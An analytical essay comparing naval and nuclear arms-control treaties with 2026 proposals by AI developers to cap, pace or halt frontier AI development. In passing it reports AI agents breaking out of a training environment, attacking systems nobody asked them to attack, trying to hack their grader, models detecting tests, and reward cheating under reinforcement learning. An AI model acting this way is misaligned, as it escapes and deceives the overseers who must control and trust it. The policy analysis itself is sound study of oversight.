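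Verification was also a serious obstacle. The Soviets refused inspections because they expected the inspectors to spy. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied this, Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese would go for the cheese. The first major nuclear agreement, in 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect without inspectors. Fearon accepts that poor monitoring ruled out some early agreements, but thinks the dispute over terms was the bigger obstacle. Dulles's memo is good evidence for this, though it shows only one side's thinking.

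The model allows only two possible deals, so neither state can offer to split the difference, as real negotiators often can. Fearon concedes that theory is unclear about delay when many compromises are possible. A separate commitment problem arises if one side expects to grow stronger. The political scientist Tingley found that this problem makes war more likely the more the declining side values the future.

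### Finding an obvious place to halt

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that rivals who cannot fully discuss a limit look for a focal point, an outcome that stands out so clearly that each can expect the other to choose it too. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies refrained from using poison gas against each other in battle, largely without negotiating about it, although Japan used it in China. "No gas" was a simpler limit than "some gas", which would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

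In the Korean War, the United States used no nuclear weapons. Schelling thought it would have been much harder to maintain a limit on their size or targets. Coasts and rivers made good boundaries for the same reason, since crossing one is clearly a new step in a way that advancing another mile is not. He suggested that restrained competition in any field depends on differences in kind that both sides can recognize.

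A finish line provides a difference of this sort. Open-ended competition has few, because each additional battleship or missile changes the total only slightly. Zero, equality and current levels stand out as possible limits, but few governments will give up a useful weapon entirely, leaders object to equality, and those behind object to freezing the leader's advantage. Negotiators therefore have to invent a line. Schelling's argument applies most strongly when rivals can barely communicate. A detailed treaty can set a limit that nobody would have guessed, though he expected prominent outcomes to attract negotiators even then.

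### Battleships and the Washington Treaty

The United States, Britain and Japan came out of the First World War with expensive battleship programmes. At the Washington conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building and scrap many of the ships they had. He based the proposed ratio between their navies roughly on existing strength, so the stopping point he invented was close to where they already stood. The treaty that followed in February 1922 became known for its 5:5:3 ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan.

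The full text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The five countries agreed, with a few exceptions, to start no new battleships for ten years, and to limit each one after that to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. They also limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. They limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster warship, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could build. The table includes the heavy cruisers, those with guns above 6.1 inches, that a second treaty capped in London in 1930.

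| Country | Battleships, total tons (1922) | Aircraft carriers, total tons (1922) | Heavy cruisers (1922) | Heavy cruisers (1930) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | no total | 18 ships, 180,000 tons |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | no total | 15 ships, 146,800 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | no total | 12 ships, 108,400 tons |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | no total | no total |
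| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | no total | no total |

Competition moved to cruisers, and navies built them as close as they could to the 10,000-ton maximum, with eight-inch guns. Historians call these ships treaty cruisers, and the first American one was the *Pensacola*, according to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018). Japan had built or started 12 heavy cruisers by 1930. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a cruiser limit, mainly because the British and Americans wanted different kinds of ship.

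The negotiators had anticipated some substitutes. To prevent a navy from putting a flight deck on a battleship and calling it a carrier, they limited carriers to ten eight-inch guns. But *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that ships below 10,000 tons did not count as carriers. Japan designed the small carrier *Ryūjō* to use this gap, which the London treaty later closed.

Nobody inspected the ships, but governments had to tell one another when they authorized a replacement battleship or carrier and when they laid its keel, along with its tonnage and main dimensions. The negotiators agreed to measure tonnage with crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel, after the United States objected to including part of the fuel. The reports were enough to count battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch. Tonnage was harder to check, and several Japanese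 and Italian cruisers later turned out to be well over the limit.

Japan accepted the smaller share partly to save money. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the treaty would reduce the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan had 55% as many battleships as the United States but only 18% of its economic output, so without a treaty it could expect to fall far below the 60% of the American total that it got. Katō's chief naval aide, the head of Japan's naval staff college, also considered American industrial power but concluded that Japan had to prepare for war as thoroughly as possible. Japan also got a promise that the United States would build no new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, which made its smaller fleet safer near home.

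The treaty lasted nearly 15 years. In London in 1930, the parties agreed not to start any replacement battleships until the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). But Japan now wanted equality, and when it did not get it, it gave the required two years' notice in December 1934. The limits expired on 31 December 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a successor treaty in which they agreed to exchange information about new ships but did not limit the total size of their fleets (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

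The Washington Treaty shifted naval competition from battleships to cruisers and did not prevent the Pacific war, but the cruiser competition was much smaller than the one it replaced. Japan's 12 heavy cruisers together weighed about as much as three 35,000-ton battleships, whereas before the treaty its navy had wanted 16 modern capital ships. The treaty also let each government know years ahead how many battleships the others could have, which gave governments less reason to build for the worst case.

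### Missile launchers and SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union ran from November 1969 to May 1972. They produced a treaty limiting missile defences and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, usually called SALT I. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union.

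Under the limits on submarines, the United States could go from 656 launch tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950. Each had to retire an older launcher for every one it added above its starting number.

Satellites made an agreement possible without the inspectors that Moscow refused, and the governments chose to count launchers largely because satellites could see them. A silo is a large hole that takes many months to build, but a satellite cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone. In the agreement, reproduced in NTI's *SALT I*, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide anything from them. A joint commission dealt with questions about compliance.

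The agreement set no limit on warheads or bombers. By 1975 the United States had three-warhead missiles in 550 of its existing silos, which gave it 1,100 more warheads than single-warhead missiles would have. It also fitted 31 submarines with 16 missiles each, and each missile typically carried about ten warheads, for a total of roughly 5,000. The Soviet Union had 308 silos for its heaviest missiles and could not add any. In the 1970s it began replacing the missiles in them with a new type that eventually carried up to ten warheads, so the same silos could hold about 3,000 warheads.

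The United States had begun deploying multiple warheads before it signed SALT I, so the agreement did not start this competition. The two governments left it outside the cap. The cruisers are better evidence that a cap can redirect competition, because navies designed them to fit the naval treaty. Huntington thought races for better weapons were less likely to end in war, but multiple warheads made each side's silos easier to destroy.

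*SALT Treaties* concludes that the Interim Agreement was not significant as an arms control measure. The Nixon administration's case for it depended on what would have happened without it. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the United States had no plans for more silos, while the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate it would have built at least 40 more in five years, but the agreement allowed it a total of 62. The notes concede that the Soviets might not have intended to add more silos, but say that doing so would now break the agreement. American planners could then prepare for a known number of launchers and avoid another "missile gap".

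The Interim Agreement was to last only five years, and the Department of State presented it as temporary until the two sides could negotiate a fuller treaty. In Fearon's terms, a short agreement gives each side less reason to hold out, and this may have helped the United States accept fewer launchers than its rival. Congress nevertheless insisted on equal numbers in the next agreement. At Vladivostok in 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads.

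When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated. They signed SALT II in 1979 and largely kept to its limits until 1986, although the Senate never ratified it. Both expected to go on dealing with each other, so the expiry date did not give them the reason to defect that players have in the last round of a game. The companion treaty on missile defences, which limited each side to 200 interceptors and later to 100, lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

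### What an invented stopping point needs

Both treaties capped something that rivals could count from a distance. Such a cap is useful only if the quantity counted stays close to what the rivals fear. Total battleship tonnage was a fair guide to naval power in 1922, though aircraft later made it a poor one. The number of launchers was already a poor guide to nuclear strength in 1972, since one launcher could hold one warhead or ten. In 1991 better verification, including on-site inspections, let the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit the number of warheads assigned to their missiles and bombers, which was a better guide.

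The parties also have to agree on who and what counts. In the SALT I talks, the Soviet delegation wanted to include British and French submarines and declared that NATO could have no more than 50, including the 41 American ones. The American delegation rejected this, and the two sides signed without settling it. They also couldn't agree on how big a missile had to be to count as heavy. Leaving these questions open made the agreement easier to sign but left arguments for later.

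The weaker side must prefer its share to an open contest. Under the formula for permanent retaliation, a smaller share makes the deal harder to sustain. Suppose an unequal deal gives the weaker side 2 a round instead of 3, while cheating still yields 5 and open competition yields 1. The weaker side keeps the deal only if δ is at least 0.75. If open competition would leave it with only 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.67. Fearon similarly finds that unequal deals are harder to enforce, but that a state with more to lose from having no deal will accept worse terms. Japan had much to lose from an unlimited building contest in 1922, but by 1934 its leaders were no longer willing to accept a smaller share to avoid one.

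Substitutes are the hardest part of limiting weapons, because negotiators have to guess which uncapped weapon will matter next. A broader cap covers more substitutes but gives the parties more to quarrel about. A ban can remove a whole category, though usually only if nobody depends on it yet. The Washington Treaty instead called for a conference after eight years to consider new technology, and the parties added cruisers to the limits in London. Eight years was a reasonable interval when a battleship could serve for 20, but limits on AI models, which developers began to propose in 2026, would need revising much more often.

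## The limits and slowdowns proposed for AI in 2026

Between September and December 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published several proposals for limiting or slowing the development of AI. AI developers first have to find something to count, whereas the naval powers of 1922 could count battleships and each knew roughly how many the others had. Developers also need someone to check the count, a rule for what happens when one of them reaches the limit, and rivals who will accept the same rule.

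### A limit on how well a model predicts text

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want.

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Developers average this loss over text that was not in the training data. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so you can calculate either number from the other, and lower is better for both. A loss of 0.70 means a perplexity of about 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

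On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing common limits on this measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. If he is right, loss tracks the source of new abilities, and would still do so even if AI systems did most of the research. OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

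*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, where Pachocki predicts further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's safety checks to become less reliable, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. A successor to the programs that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble would be one sign that they can. Further limits would follow the first.

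The first limit would have to come soon to catch the change he predicts. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. At the new pace, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.70 in about eight months, instead of the four and a half years it would take at the old pace.

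The evidence for the acceleration comes from 13 models and a small amount of test text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement because the test text comes from OpenAI's own code.

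Comparing companies is even harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose a model from each company predicted the same file equally well, with a total loss of 80. If OpenAI's model divided the file into 100 tokens and Anthropic's into 125, their average losses would be 0.80 and 0.64. Anthropic's average would be below the range that concerns Pachocki.

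Developers could fix this by measuring loss on the same text and dividing the total by the number of characters. But a developer that had the text could train on it, so an outside body would have to keep it secret and run the test. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common ways to test models and check each other's safety claims, according to Stanciuc, but he doesn't say where the first limit should be.

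### Similar loss, different ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which the Japanese site oaoage summarizes in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can alter the measured loss by changing how they organise training or format the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

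Kaplan supports the first point with figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) scored 130, 133 and 140, also with nearly the same loss. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

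Mowshowitz finds the same problem in OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit on loss would hardly have constrained OpenAI in those years, because the company was making nearly all its progress in other ways. Such a limit would constrain OpenAI much more now that pretraining is improving quickly again.

A limit on loss would probably redirect some effort but still reduce the total, like the naval treaty that moved competition to cruisers. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate the reduction. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most halve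 the speed of progress. Keeping the limit for two years would then delay progress by about one year, with a range of 6 to 16 months based on Ivanov's confidence interval.

Ivanov is not sure the result transfers. If developers could improve their models in only one way, they would presumably spend far more on it, and the delay would shrink. Kaplan's third drawback is also serious, because reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can learn to get the reward by cheating.

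OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than they appear to. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to collaborate with OpenAI on shared measures. According to oaoage, Anthropic intends to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These quantities are closer to what people fear than perplexity is, but they are harder to measure. METR needed 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data to estimate AI's effect on research at that one company.

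### Limits that may loosen

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader version of Pachocki's idea. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

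Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, but they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to developers that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

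That criticism is fair for this limit, because it has no number and so nobody can break it. The criticism goes too far when applied to limits that move, since a limit can hold a developer back for as long as it stays in place.

Altman and Brockman have some evidence that OpenAI will stop. In September, the company paused work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment. According to Constantin, OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are needed to keep cautious developers from falling behind, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The pause shows that OpenAI may stop after something has gone wrong, but it would be harder to stop at a number fixed in advance when nothing has gone wrong and a rival is close behind.

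OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that the limits should preserve commercial competition, which it says drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of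 dollars of damage.

He called his proposal "pacing" and stressed that it did not mean halting training or technical progress. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

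Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second needs help from governments because, as Amodei noted, some of the most useful kinds of coordination raise legal difficulties. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei did not think the steps had to happen strictly in order.

Some campaigners proposed a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks it made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

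Parekh reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all supported the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. Supporting a slowdown in general is easier than accepting a particular limit, so the quick agreement is little evidence of how the four would respond to a specific number. By late November the companies had agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards, and Amodei wrote that the accord recommended industry-wide steps similar to his outside evaluators.

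### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh summarizes its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release. The government or licensed testers could block both training and release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, much as supervisors do in banks. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The outline specifies who would check compliance with the thresholds and what would happen if a developer failed to meet them, which Altman and Brockman did not.

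The remaining principle is a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which staff may still use the model for safety and security work. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

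Suppose a developer needs each model's help to build the next, and makes no progress during such a wait. The table shows how many generations of models it could produce in a year.

| Wait after each model | Building a model takes 120 days | Building a model takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.0 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference to a developer that needs four months to build each model. But a fixed wait matters more as AI speeds up research, so it most affects the process that Amodei fears. With a 90-day wait, a developer that could build a model in 30 days would produce three generations a year, the same number as a developer that took 120 days and never waited.

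The table overstates the effect, because older models could keep doing research during the wait. A developer might also split one large improvement into several small ones, so that no new model counted as significantly more capable. Still, a wait has an advantage over a ceiling, because nobody has to agree on how capable AI should become.

The speed limit depends on outside evaluators, because satellite images cannot show whether a company is waiting. Only people with access to the company's systems could confirm which model its researchers were using, and for what. Anthropic has begun working with some outside evaluators.

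Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be half of a three-month lead. Parekh adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei described these measures as experiments and did not promise to make them permanent.

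### Proposals for a full halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The short statement included no proposal for a test for superintelligence or an inspector.

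A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty that would provide both. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times that amount, according to outside estimates. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor their use.

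Calculations are easier to define than intelligence, and the chips that perform them are physical objects. But better methods let developers get more ability from the same number of calculations, which weakens a limit on calculations, so the draft treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks gains from better methods are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

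The proposal would be much harder to enforce than the missile agreements. Governments could count missile silos by satellite, but 16 chips fit into a couple of servers, and a researcher can work on algorithms almost anywhere. Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards, and governments would have to decide which research to forbid. Developers have also already passed the proposed limit, so they would have to give up something valuable. However, a halt is a simple rule, and Schelling's reasoning about poison gas suggests that "no larger training runs" would be easier to maintain than a limit that changes every year.

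Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Supporters of a halt could accept the first two points and still reject the third. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, whoever builds it first will lose control of it, and a slower approach only postpones the disaster.

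### What China would accept

The United States and China took a first, much smaller step in September 2026, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed SALT I.

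The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not accept permanent second place. This is a problem for the third of Amodei's steps, because he wants coordination that preserves the American lead. He also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips during negotiations.

Amodei has a practical reason for the restrictions. He estimates, according to Parekh, that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China, so a slowdown of a year or two in the democracies alone could erase the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and has room for reasonable precautions. But if export controls keep China well behind while American companies slow down, China has little to gain from an agreement that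 makes the gap permanent.

Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because it expected to do worse without a treaty, and it withdrew when it no longer believed that. China might similarly accept second place for a while if it feared a decisive American advantage or an uncontrollable AI. Goldstein and Salib's point would then apply when the agreement came up for renewal.

A speed limit that applies equally to the United States and China preserves the gap between them, whereas a common ceiling lets the country that is behind catch up while the leader waits. If China is nine months behind and a ceiling stays in place for a year, the two could end the year level. A Chinese government unwilling to stay behind permanently might therefore accept a ceiling and reject a speed limit, while an American government that wanted to keep its lead would prefer the speed limit. And if Graylin is right that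 China is mostly competing to spread AI through its economy, a ceiling above China's present level would do little to hinder that.

### Whether pacing serves the companies that propose it

A coordinated slowdown could suit the leading companies. Amodei writes that it would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, and he acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulations that benefit it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the delay and the waiting period, according to Parekh, so investors did not seem to think these measures would hurt the company much.

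The outline for legislation is some evidence against this suspicion, because the rules would apply to Anthropic and its closest rivals but not to smaller companies. Huang also has a financial interest in his position, since a slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

Anthropic's behaviour is a better reason for doubt. METR published its estimate of the company's acceleration less than two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out the contrast. The six-week delay came later and may mark a change, but it is short compared with the year or two that Amodei thinks developers could use.

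Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei wants to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. This works best if Anthropic is in the lead, so it has to build more capable AI as fast as its rivals do. Mowshowitz thinks the company's best practices are still badly inadequate, so speeding up both the race to the top and the race to build more capable AI is a bad trade. Amodei admits there is a tension, and he also admits that a company in second place can influence its rivals to some extent.

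### A finish line or a series of gates

The limits that the companies proposed are better described as gates, which a developer may pass once it has met a condition. None is a finish line, since Pachocki expects successive limits, and Altman and Brockman say that theirs may loosen. A developer that reaches a gate still has reason to compete, and every developer will want to be ready when the gate opens.

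The effect of a slowdown depends largely on whether all laboratories can proceed at the same time. Pachocki writes of waiting until "our ability" to understand and monitor AI is good enough, which suggests a shared condition. Kaplan describes the same proposal as each laboratory waiting until its own ability has improved.

Suppose the leader reaches a limit three months before its closest rival. If everyone has to wait six months for a shared advance in monitoring, the rival catches up and they resume level. Many models of races predict the greatest effort when rivals are level, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a narrow lead makes the leading team less careful. The months after a shared limit was lifted could therefore be especially dangerous, unless the next limit was close. If each developer could continue as soon as it had proved that its own safeguards worked, the leader could keep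 its lead, but it would have a strong reason to rush the proof.

Gates could improve the competition by rewarding research into better ways of monitoring AI. Developers now gain little commercially from this research, but a gate that opened only when monitoring improved would make it as valuable to them as a better model. They would also want to declare that they had met the condition, just as they have wanted to declare AGI, so someone else would have to decide whether they had.

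Even the proposed halts are conditional. The signatories of the 2025 statement named the conditions for lifting their ban, and the draft treaty would last until development could proceed safely. These halts would stop development earlier than the other proposals and set stricter conditions for resuming it. If researchers never found a reliable way to monitor and control more capable AI, the halt would be permanent. Developers could still compete over products, prices and whatever else the limit did not cover.
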